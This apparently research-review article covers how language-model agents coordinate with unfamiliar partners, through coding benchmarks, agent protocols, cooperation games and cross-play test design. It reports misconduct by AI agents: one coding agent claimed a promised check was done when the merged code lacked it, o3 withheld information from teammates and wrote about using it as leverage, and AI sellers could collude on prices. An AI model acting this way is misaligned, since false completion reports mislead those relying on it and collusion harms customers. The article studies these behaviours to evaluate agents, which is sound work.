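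Conversations that began with a plan ended in conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. Successful pairs also mentioned more line numbers and file names. As with grounding in the maze, these are correlations, so an agent that opens with a precise plan may just be better at the task.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the merged program didn't contain it. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as not answering a direct question about which approach to take.

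They suspect that models have learned to doubt claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be lying but unhelpful with a partner on another machine. The Grok 3 game suggests that more trust wouldn't be enough. That pair failed because each agent believed a false or misread report. A better response is to make claims easier to check, for instance by pasting the exact line that defines a new function so that the partner can write code to fit it. In successful runs, agents sometimes proposed two complete ways to divide the work and let the partner pick one, which left little to misinterpret.

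This may also explain why messages helped more in Alem than in *CooperBench*. If a teammate in Alem promises to strike a rock on the next step and doesn't, the others can find out almost at once and try again. In *CooperBench*, a coding agent discovers that its partner broke a promise only after the merge, when it's too late to respond.

### What a communication standard can fix

If conversation is unreliable, developers could try using a common standard to specify in advance more of how agents interact. Of the two best-known standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, defines how an agent finds and uses tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) defines how one agent hands work to another.

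An agent that uses A2A publishes a card listing what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Each task has a number and a recorded state, such as "working", "completed", "rejected" or "input required". As Ghumare explains, each agent's model, memory and plans remain private. Both agents still know which task they are discussing and whether it has finished, and the one that delegates the task leads, at least for that task.

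Agents still have to settle for themselves what the words in a message mean. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that two agents can exchange a valid "book_flight" request without necessarily agreeing on what it requires or what "New York" refers to. An older standard, FIPA-ACL, let agents name the vocabulary they were using, but this label didn't help agents whose vocabularies differed.

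*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such standards and found that most specify delivery and format well but do little to help agents check that they understand each other. It found no support in MCP for clarifying a request, maintaining shared context or verifying that an action matches what the sender intended. It rated A2A higher, with explicit support for clarification and context and partial support for verification. An A2A agent told to "book a flight to Springfield" can pause the task and ask which Springfield, but only if it notices that there is more than one. Neither copy of Grok 3 noticed that (1,2) was ambiguous, so a way to ask for clarification wouldn't have helped them.

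Differences in format are easier to catch than differences in how agents interpret a message. According to Ghumare, a program written for version 0.3 of A2A gets an error if it contacts an agent that accepts only version 1.0. But if two agents in a maze write coordinates in a different order, every message looks valid, and the mistake appears only when they hit a wall. A standard for maze agents could prevent this by fixing the order, but it wouldn't cover agents doing other tasks, such as editing software or planning a trip.

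Standards also don't specify how a group reaches a joint decision. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) found that none of the five they examined defines a way to vote, to record a minority's objections or to pass a disputed decision to a person. If five agents have to decide whether a system meets safety rules, they can exchange arguments through A2A, but it has no rule for when the matter is settled. Developers could add such rules as extensions to A2A, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had by mid-2026.

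A standard also helps only if both sides adopt it, and nobody can force them to, as Davidson and colleagues object. Almost all the teams in the 3D soccer league ignored their optional message format, but A2A has attracted more support. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reported that its supporters had grown from just over 50 organisations to more than 150 in a year. But Rijo's count of AI firms showed that organisations can support a standard without using it.

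The objection is weaker where one company controls access to a platform. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to communicate with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Developers who want their app's agent to work with Celia have a strong reason to adopt A2A. When two agents meet outside such a platform, no platform owner sets the rules, and the agents may have to agree on a format before they can discuss the task.

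## Whether agents choose to cooperate with strangers

A platform owner can make every agent accept requests in the same format, but an agent that understands a request may still ignore it. Agents had no reason to ignore requests in most of the tasks described so far, because all partners received the same reward. Once agents have their own goals or work for different clients, an agent may fail to cooperate because it is unable or unwilling to help. Inability to follow a plan calls for a clearer one, but an unwilling agent needs a reason to cooperate.

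### What survives without a common reward

An agent still benefits from working out what kind of partner it has, but it now has to learn what the partner wants as well as how it acts. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested this in two grid games with one teammate. In the simpler game, two agents have to meet in one of four corners, and each corner is worth 1 to an agent that wants it and 0 to one that doesn't. An agent can also go to the centre alone for 0.2. It sees a noisy cue about which corners its teammate wants, but would misread any one corner only about 1% of the time.

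An agent should head for a corner that is one of its goals if the chance of its teammate coming too is above 0.2. When the two agents' goals are different corners, that chance is close to zero and the agent should take the centre. Every learning method in the study sometimes went to a corner anyway, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the centre less than 30% of the time. In the second game, in which agents gather fruit, the study's proposed method pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time because it learns to choose a goal separately from learning to reach it. But it also made the opposite mistake, passing up joint goals that its teammate shared and that offered a higher reward.

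Predicting the teammate's actions, a common technique in ad hoc teamwork, still helped. In the fruit game, it raised the agent's average return by 142.6% when there was no cue about what the teammate wanted, but by only 5.5% when the cue was clear. An agent that isn't told what its partner wants can make up for much of the missing information by watching what the partner does.

Other lessons don't carry over as well. The fictitious co-play agent of Strouse and colleagues learned to deliver soup even with a partner that did almost nothing, which is sensible when both cooks earn the same. If the work uses up the agent's own resources and the partner keeps part of the proceeds, the same habit makes the agent easy to free-ride on. A team's total score also becomes a poor measure of a good teammate, because it can be high even if one agent does all the work and the other takes all the profit.

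### When helping costs nothing

The easiest test of willingness to cooperate is a task in which helping takes nothing from the helper. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses such a task for teams of ten agents. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory shows which agents hold which pieces. Agents can request and send pieces without limit or charge, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns the revenue, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own earnings. But the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

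The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. A team of ten copies of o3 finished only 34, while ten copies of the weaker o3-mini finished 103.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. A low score in this version suggests agents are withholding information. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggests agents are bad at asking or submitting. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the simple program's 204. The last two columns cover runs with nothing automated, in which agents received either explicit instructions for the best policy or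 a \$1,000 bonus for each piece of information they shared, compared with \$10,000 for a finished task.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit policy | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
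| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly in the ordinary game, but for opposite reasons. o3 did almost perfectly once its teammates' answers were guaranteed, so it knew how to ask and submit. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at the rest of the job. Even moderate withholding does a lot of damage here, because a task needs four pieces. o3 answered about 60% of requests, and if each piece arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive only $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of the time unless the agent asks again.

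The agents also kept private notes, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Yadav and colleagues found no such phrases in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that o3 withheld information deliberately rather than because it misunderstood the task. But one of its notes reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although agents always keep the information they send. o3 seems to have treated the task as a market in which giving information away means losing it. If so, it misunderstood the task, even if it withheld information deliberately.

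The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests for the agents, and unwillingness doesn't explain why they would do worse with less to do. In that version o3-mini still answered 77% of requests, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95%. Almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. It may have handled the automatic requests badly.

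A small bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it had lacked a reason to share. Yadav and colleagues argue that such bonuses help unwilling models and explicit policies help incompetent ones, but GPT-5 mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the explicit policy than from the bonus. The policy also includes an instruction to send what others ask for, which would explain this result. A designer can therefore try clear instructions first, without knowing whether an agent is unwilling or incompetent.

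The study found no correlation between general capability and performance, but it tested only eight models, too few to rule one out. Because every agent worked with copies of itself, the experiment also doesn't show how models would treat strangers. It does show that some models withhold help even from their own copies when helping would not disadvantage them.

### When helping has a price

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired different models in games where players give up points by cooperating. The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to help the other. In the *CoopEval* version, both get 2 points if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player therefore earns 1 point more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both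 help.

The other three games have the same conflict in different forms. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a partner, who can share the returns or keep them. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price between 2 and 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense.

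The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. In games played only once, all the models newer than GPT-4o almost always refused to cooperate. Other researchers had linked such free-riding to reasoning models, but here the newer models without reasoning did it too. This differs from o3's behaviour in the information game because Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points, and refusing does that. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It averaged 0.72 points in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed by refusing.

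The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose a partner helps until the first refusal and never again after that. Helping it throughout earns $5 \times 2 = 10$ points, while refusing from the start earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four others, or 7.
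- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner acted in its last three rounds. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator helps if both players delegate and refuses on behalf of anyone who delegates alone, so delegating is safe.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a player who refuses must pay 2 points to one who helps, helping earns 2 and refusing earns 1, whatever the other player does.

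The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 is the score if everyone refuses and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to whichever models earn more, and measured the average score once the mix of models had adjusted. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
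|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, so the large differences come from how the models used them. Contracts and mediation did best, even though the models had to write the proposals themselves and vote on which to use. Without the vote, players with several similar proposals would have had to coordinate on which one to follow. Conventions and focal points therefore still matter when interests conflict, since agents that are all willing to cooperate may still have to settle on one way to do it.

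Mediation and contracts are also the hardest arrangements for strangers to set up, because mediation requires a mediator both sides trust and contracts require someone who can enforce the payments. Either one is a kind of prior agreement. Repeated interaction requires neither, but it works only if the same partners meet again.

### When the partners change

Cooperation fell from 0.59 when players met the same partner repeatedly to 0.32 and 0.23 when they met someone new each round under the two versions of reputation. The gap between those two versions could be due to chance, because scores differ a lot between games. In the traveler's dilemma, sellers earn 5 each if neither undercuts the other and 2 each if both undercut as far as they can. Average earnings in that game fell from 3.08 to about 2.1.

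The models made poor use of a partner's record of past behaviour. They refused 80% to 100% of the time when the partner had refused in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A short record is also ambiguous, because a player that refuses to help a known free-rider looks like a free-rider to the next partner. A fuller record supplied the missing information, but the models did not cooperate more when they had it.

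This is a problem for agents that deal with one stranger after another. People may do better, since Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more when they couldn't expect the recipient to repay them. But that experiment used a different game, so the comparison is rough.

### The Concordia contest

These games reduce cooperation to a few options with known payoffs, whereas an agent dealing with real strangers has to persuade them, haggle with them or warn them off in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference that tested agents in such exchanges. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model acts as game master and determines the results of each agent's actions. In one scenario, workers can force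 their boss to raise wages if enough of them strike, but each striker loses a day's pay. In others, merchants haggle over fruit and villages negotiate a defence against raiders.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested them in scenarios and with partners they hadn't seen, a method taken from the Melting Pot tests for reinforcement-learning agents. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding deals that also benefited others. The average score was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that the organisers had marked in advance as needing skills such as persuasion or negotiation, and the weakest agents were particularly poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

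The agents' rankings changed when their partners changed. After the first phase, the top five agents and the baseline played one another in a final. The agent that had ranked first came last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. Only 24 rating points had separated those two in the first phase, so their original order may have been partly luck, but the winner led by 128 points in the final.

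All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. The contest therefore compared the programs that teams wrote around the model, and its low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### A stranger who exploits help

The ideal partner in ad hoc teamwork adapts to its teammates and does whatever they leave undone. A stranger can exploit such a partner by accepting help and never returning it. Whether an agent should refuse to help such a stranger depends on how much the agent loses by helping and how likely the two are to meet again. In the information game of Yadav and colleagues, an exploiter takes nothing from the agent that helps it, so withholding help did not protect anyone.

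When helping has a price, the agent has to weigh two mistakes. Suppose a stranger is a reciprocator with probability $q$, meaning that it helps in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Otherwise it is an exploiter and never helps. The agent can refuse throughout, or it can help once and then copy the stranger. If $\delta$ is the probability of another round, the prisoner's dilemma gives these expected totals, with the values for $\delta = 0.8$:

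| | Reciprocator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Help first, then copy | $\frac{2}{1-\delta} = 10$ | $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = 4$ |
| Refuse throughout | $3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = 7$ | $\frac{1}{1-\delta} = 5$ |

Helping first is the better policy if

$$q > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

With an 80% chance of another round, the agent should help first if more than a quarter of strangers are reciprocators. At 60%, more than two thirds must be reciprocators, and at 50% or below the agent should always refuse. It should therefore refuse a stranger a one-off favour that would leave it worse off, unless something like a contract or a reputation makes up for the lack of future rounds. GPT-4o helped anyway in the single games and took losses as a result.

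However, mistaken suspicion can lose an agent more points than mistaken trust. At $\delta = 0.8$, trusting an exploiter once loses 1 point, while refusing a reciprocator loses 3. If both players copy each other's previous move but one of them refuses in the first round, they take turns helping and refusing for as long as they play, much like the two lever players who keep swapping levers. They then average 1.5 points per round instead of 2.

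*CoopEval* gives some evidence for this reply. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused to contribute in the first round, even when they would meet the same players again. They lost little by this in the equal mix of models, averaging between 1.14 and 1.16 points, compared with 1.16 to 1.20 for the others. After the simulated users had switched to the more successful models, these three earned between 1.24 and 1.31 against the new mix, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned about 1.49 out of a possible 1.5. The models differ in other ways too, but this is the pattern the formula predicts. Early trust earns more when enough of the other players return it, and an agent meeting a stranger for the first time may not know whether enough of them will.

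An agent can reduce the risk of helping first by starting small, for example by sharing one harmless file before a whole project. If the first round is worth a tenth as much as the later ones, an agent that trusts an exploiter loses 0.1 points, and helping first is worthwhile if just 2.5% of strangers are reciprocators. But a patient exploiter can behave well while the stakes are low and cheat once they rise, so the agent also has to limit what it can lose in any later step.

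Sometimes an agent should refuse to cooperate even with a stranger who would reciprocate, because their cooperation would harm other people. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, Tewolde and colleagues give two sellers the full score for cooperation if both keep their price at 5, but the sellers' customers would call that price-fixing. The researchers warn that their methods could support collusion. An agent that undercuts the other seller gets a low score in this game but may still be obeying the law and doing what its client and the customers want.

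## How to test language-model agents with strangers

An agent's cooperation score depends on how the test defines cooperation, as the example of the two sellers who keep their price at 5 shows. It also depends on the agent's partners, who speaks first and how the tester words the task. The table lists the parts of a fuller test and a failure that each part would catch.

| Part of the test | Failure it would catch | Reported by |
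|---|---|---|
| Attempts alone | GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but reached the goal in only 1% of games with a copy of itself | Davidson and colleagues |
| Partners from other companies | Gemini 3 Pro's programs understood each other's light signals in Cat and Dog, but other models' programs often misread them | Hayler and colleagues |
| Both speaking orders | Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini did far worse in mazes when GPT-4.1 mini opened | Davidson and colleagues |
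| Several wordings | Qwen3-14B chose the safe plan in Cat and Dog less often when the light signals had different names | Hayler and colleagues |
| Repeated meetings | Networks trained on Overcooked hardly improved over 100 rounds with the same partner | Jing and colleagues |
| A program on one side of the exchange | o3 knew how to ask for information but withheld it from teammates | Yadav and colleagues |
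| Partners that exploit help | GPT-4o often helped in one-off games and earned less than it would have by refusing | Tewolde and colleagues |
| People as partners | Agents trained by fictitious co-play beat E3T agents in cross-play, but people delivered fewer soups with them | Kang and colleagues |

### The cross-play table

A cross-play table has a row for each agent in the first seat and a column for each agent in the second. Each cell holds the average score of one pair, and the diagonal holds the scores of agents paired with copies of themselves. The conclusions we can draw from the other cells depend on how closely the two agents are related.

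The most similar unfamiliar partners are two outputs of the same model. A tester can ask a model twice for a program that plays both roles, then pair the first player's half of one program with the second player's half of the other. This test catches arbitrary choices that vary between the model's outputs, but it misses conventions peculiar to the model that appear in all of them. The table gives three examples from Hayler and colleagues.

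| Game and model | Both halves of one program | Two programs by that model | Paired with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Hoc Conventions, Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | -5.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 | -5.0 | -68.3 | -34.8 |
| Permuted Levers, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |

In Ad Hoc Conventions, a pair that always shows the answer earns 50, so Gemini's programs look perfect until they are paired with another model's. Claude's programs for Narrow Tunnel also look perfect at first, but pairing them with each other shows that they aren't. In Permuted Levers, where the maximum is 10, Claude's programs do worst with their own copies because both copies keep swapping levers at the same time. The figures in the middle column are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

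The distinction is less clear for agents that choose one action at a time, because they never write down a complete plan. Hayler and colleagues count a pair of such agents as self-play if both run the same model. They reason that companies may train a model to work well with copies of itself, for example when one agent hands parts of a job to several copies.

Two models from one company probably share some training data and methods, so they may work better together than with outside models. The maze scores from Davidson and colleagues give this some support. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36 with a copy of itself and at most 0.36 with GPT-4.1, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it averaged 0.71 when Flash opened and 0.61 when Flash-Lite opened. However, Flash was also a better maze partner in general, averaging 0.76 with a copy of itself, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1 with its own copy. And Gemini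 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than Flash, averaged 0.54 and 0.58 with Flash-Lite, apparently because Pro's messages were so short. Testing models from the same company together is useful if that company combines its own large and small models, but it's a poor substitute for testing with an outside model.

Pairing models from different companies comes closest to the real problem. Ni and colleagues give the general version of this test, which pairs agents trained by two different methods instead of agents from two runs of the same method. For language models, the tester should also vary the software around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools, since these are likely to differ between companies. A low score is hard to interpret, because the two agents may have misunderstood each other or one of them may do badly with every partner.

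### A bad match or a weak partner

One way to tell these apart is to compare a mixed pair's score with the score each model gets when paired with a copy of itself. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' average maze scores for three OpenAI models. The model named in each row spoke first.

| | o3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
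| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The calculation that follows is not in their paper, but it uses only their published results. If o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together performed halfway between their scores with copies, they would average

$$\frac{0.88 + 0.39}{2} = 0.635$$

The mixed pair averaged 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The first average is 0.135 above the halfway point between the scores of paired o3 copies and paired GPT-4.1 mini copies, and the second is 0.015 below it. Combining the paper's 95% intervals gives margins of ±0.04 and ±0.06 for these differences, so the pair scored clearly above the halfway point when o3 opened and roughly matched it otherwise. The success rates follow the same pattern. Copies of o3 reached the goal in 66% of games and copies of GPT-4.1 mini in 1%, which puts the halfway point at 33.5%. The mixed pair reached it in 52% of games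 when o3 opened and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

The pairing of Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which come from different companies, is more worrying. With their own copies, they averaged 0.41 and 0.39. Paired with each other, they averaged 0.42 when Grok 3 went first, but when GPT-4.1 mini went first they averaged only 0.16 and never reached the goal. Neither model's score with its own copy would have predicted that drop.

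Ni and colleagues grouped partners by a similarity measure that uses division instead of subtraction. It is 1.09 for o3 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.73 for Grok 3 with GPT-4.1 mini. Because the measure averages over the two speaking orders, it doesn't show the difference between them.

The main limit of the calculation is that the halfway point is an arbitrary baseline. Suppose a pair reaches the goal only if both agents do their part, and each does so independently with its own probability, $p$ for o3 and $q$ for GPT-4.1 mini. Copies then succeed with probability $p^2$ or $q^2$, and the mixed pair with probability

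$$pq = \sqrt{0.66 \times 0.01} \approx 0.08$$

By this standard, the mixed pair did remarkably well in both orders. If one thinks a strong agent should be able to make up for a weak partner, the baseline is the 66% that o3 scored with a copy of itself, and the pair fell short of that in both orders. The choice of baseline matters much less for Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose average scores with copies of themselves were nearly equal.

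Scores with copies are also an imperfect measure of skill. Claude Sonnet 4's low score with its copy, for example, partly reflects a flaw in the grading, so almost any mixed pair that includes it will look good by comparison. TeamworkAGD, the soccer measure that subtracts skill from results in mixed teams, had the same problem. All these scores come from one task and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

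### Choosing held-out partners

The difficulty of the test depends largely on the partners. In the Concordia contest that Smith and colleagues describe, for example, the agents' ranking changed with their partners. A large pool of partners is effectively a single partner if they all call for the same response, as ten agents would if they all switched the light on for a cat.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a way to choose test partners that need different responses. They first train a large set of candidates, giving each one the game's ordinary reward plus bonuses or penalties for a few events, such as picking up a dish. The ordinary reward keeps the candidates from sabotaging the team. Alongside each candidate, they train an approximate best response to it.

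They then choose a set of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible, which they call best-response diversity. For each best response $i$, they count how often each kind of event occurs and store the counts in a list $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix $K$. For two partners, with the lists scaled to length 1, this is

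$$\det K = 1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2$$

The diversity is 0 if both partners need a cook who only fetches dishes, because the lists are identical, and 1 if one needs a dish fetcher and the other an onion fetcher. The test also includes half-trained versions of the chosen partners, so the agent meets different levels of skill.

Best-response proximity divides an agent's score with a partner by the best response's score with that partner. Suppose the best response delivers 10 soups with a capable partner and 2 with a clumsy one. One agent delivers 8 soups with the capable partner and none with the clumsy one, and another delivers 6 and 2. Both average 4 soups, but their average proximities are 0.4 and 0.8, because the second agent matches the best response with the clumsy partner.

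Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, testing with the chosen partners produced the same ranking as testing with people, a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.60 for agents that imitate people and 0.10 for self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, it was 0.90 for both the chosen partners and the imitators, and 0.70 for self-play agents. Five methods in two kitchens aren't much evidence, but the self-play rankings had large errors. They placed a method called COLE first in one kitchen and second in the other, though it came fourth with people in both. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to write the list of events by hand, and that the list may not cover the partners an agent will actually meet.

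Training a best response to every language model would take a lot of compute. Testers can use less by having many candidate agents play with each possible partner and treating the highest score with that partner as the score a best response would get. If the same candidates do well with two partners, those partners probably need similar responses, and testers can drop one of them.

An agent may also have to join a group that already has its own habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a protocol that tests this by placing agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar players. Agents can train in the environment for as long as their designers like, but they meet the *background population*, a set of players held out of training, only during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the protocol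 to more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios.

In *visitor mode*, the background players outnumber the agents under test, which usually tests whether a newcomer can pick up the group's conventions. In *resident mode*, the agents under test are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. A company could test both by putting one of its agents among four from a competitor, then four of its agents with one of the competitor's.

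The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the background players lose reward when the new agents arrive, and whether any loss falls on a few of them. This matters in mixed-motive tasks, where an agent that takes help and never returns it can have a high main score. But neither measure includes anyone outside the game, such as customers harmed when two sellers fix prices.

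Testing with unfamiliar partners is harder for language models, because their training data may include descriptions of a published game and its solution. Testers therefore need new games as well as new partners.

### How many games, and under what conditions

A full table for ten agents has 100 cells, so playing 50 games per cell takes 5,000 games. Even then, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 games per cell. Small samples can be badly misleading, as when replaying the soccer games moved a team from last place to third. Hayler and colleagues played only five games per cell in their cross-play test with newer models. Grok 4.5 averaged 0 with a copy of itself in Cat and Dog, with a standard error of 4.18, so its true average could be almost anywhere from -10 to 10, the full range of the scale.

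If the agents are fixed programs, extra games between the same two add little. Two programs that disagree about what the light means will disagree every time, so the tester learns more by asking the models for new programs. In very short games, the tester can also ask each model for its move many times in every possible situation and record how often it chooses each move. If the players act only on what they see, the tester can use these frequencies to calculate any pair's expected score without running a match between them.

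Evaluators should report failure rates alongside average scores, because a client may care a great deal about how often a team fails. Hayler and colleagues point out that in Tiny Hanabi, a pair that earns 10 in 80% of games and nothing in the rest averages 8, the same as a pair that always takes the safe 8.

If agents talk freely, a language model usually has to read the transcript and work out what they agreed, and it can get this wrong. Davidson and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade a sample of maze dialogues that GPT-4.1 had graded. At least one of the two disagreed on 29% of the dialogues GPT-4.1 had counted as successes and 5% of those it had counted as failures. The average scores hardly changed, but a grader that is reliable on average can still be biased against one model. The graders agreed least about GPT-5, and a manual check showed that the games they had marked as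 failures were successes.

Since wording alone can change a model's choices, testers should run each game in several versions that keep the same rewards but change the names, order or language. At least one version should describe the task differently to each partner, because agents from different companies may not receive the same text.

First meetings and repeated meetings need separate scores. When paired with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast did badly in single games of Cat and Dog but very well in the ten rounds of Ad Hoc Conventions. By contrast, an agent that always shows its partner the answer does the right thing in a single game but gives up half the available points over ten rounds. Jing and colleagues keep the partner's policy fixed across rounds, so any improvement must come from the agent under test. That is a sensible first step, but real partners adapt too, so a second run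 should include some that do.

People are the slowest and most expensive partners, so it makes sense to use them to check the results from automated partners. If both rank a handful of agents in the same order, the tester can put more trust in the automated partners. People also provide a realistic standard. In Hint-Guess, human players succeed about 75% of the time, so an agent doesn't need a perfect score to match them. The tester should also ask people how they found working with the agent. Wang and colleagues found that people's opinions generally agreed with the scores, but participants in Jha and colleagues' study preferred the agent with which they scored lower.

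### Whether small games predict deployed behaviour

One objection is that an agent's results in Cat and Dog might have nothing to do with how it behaves at work. An agent that books travel will never have to use a light bulb to describe an animal, and it can ask its partner a question, look something up or call a person.

Hayler and colleagues reply that success in their games is "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. Each game isolates a problem that larger tasks also contain, such as deciding who goes first. In a large task, a bad result might come from poor planning or memory, so it is hard to tell whether coordination was the problem. In their reduced version of Hanabi, they also found that most failures came from conventions that only one player was following, as in Cat and Dog.

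There is good evidence that success in a small game doesn't show that an agent can cooperate on other tasks. GPT-5 had almost no trouble cooperating with a copy of itself in the maze, but in Khatua and colleagues' coding tasks, pairs of GPT-5 agents did much worse than one agent working alone. The coding agents couldn't see each other's files, a difficulty the maze doesn't test.

The claim that success is necessary seems too strong. An agent that fails when it can only switch a light on or off may succeed when it can send a message. Success in a small game is necessary only if the deployed task contains the same problem and offers no way around it. Two self-driving cars that meet in a narrow street without a radio link face much the same problem as the players in Narrow Tunnel. Booking agents that can write to each other don't have the problem posed by Cat and Dog, but they still have to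 make sure that they mean the same thing by the same words, as the agents in the maze do.

Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the gap between working alone and working together is wider in real jobs than in their mazes. That may be right for jobs in which agents see less of each other's work. But the gap could be narrower in some jobs, because real jobs can provide tools for checking a partner's claims, which the mazes lack.

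A tester should start from the deployed task, list the points at which the two agents could misunderstand or block each other, and pick small games that contain those problems. An agent that fails these games needs a closer look before it gets any real permissions. One that passes still needs a trial on a realistic copy of the job, with partners from other companies. If the tester puts the same agents through both stages, a rank correlation between the two sets of results will show how well the games predict which agents do better in the trial.

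## Training and instructing language-model agents to work with strangers

A developer whose agent fails such a trial can give it better instructions or change its training. Instructions take little computing power and work even on a model that the developer can't retrain, but the agent has to apply them correctly in each new situation. Training can change habits that instructions don't, but it takes far more computing power, and the agent may learn to work only with its training partners.

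### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues tested a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that independent developers would all add to their agents' prompts. It serves the same purpose as an agreed training rule such as other-play. The text doesn't mention any particular game, so it can't specify in advance what the light means in Cat and Dog.

The hand-written version rules out any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The two tests for such a convention are whether a different, equivalent signal could replace the one used and whether the players could swap roles. The first test rules out "on means cat", because "on means dog" would work just as well, but removing the barrier is allowed.

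Each cell in the table gives the failure rate and average score for text agents that received this version and played with copies of themselves. Results in the other two games hardly changed.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with the text | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53%, -0.75 | 0%, 5.00 | 9%, 4.50 | 0%, 5.00 |
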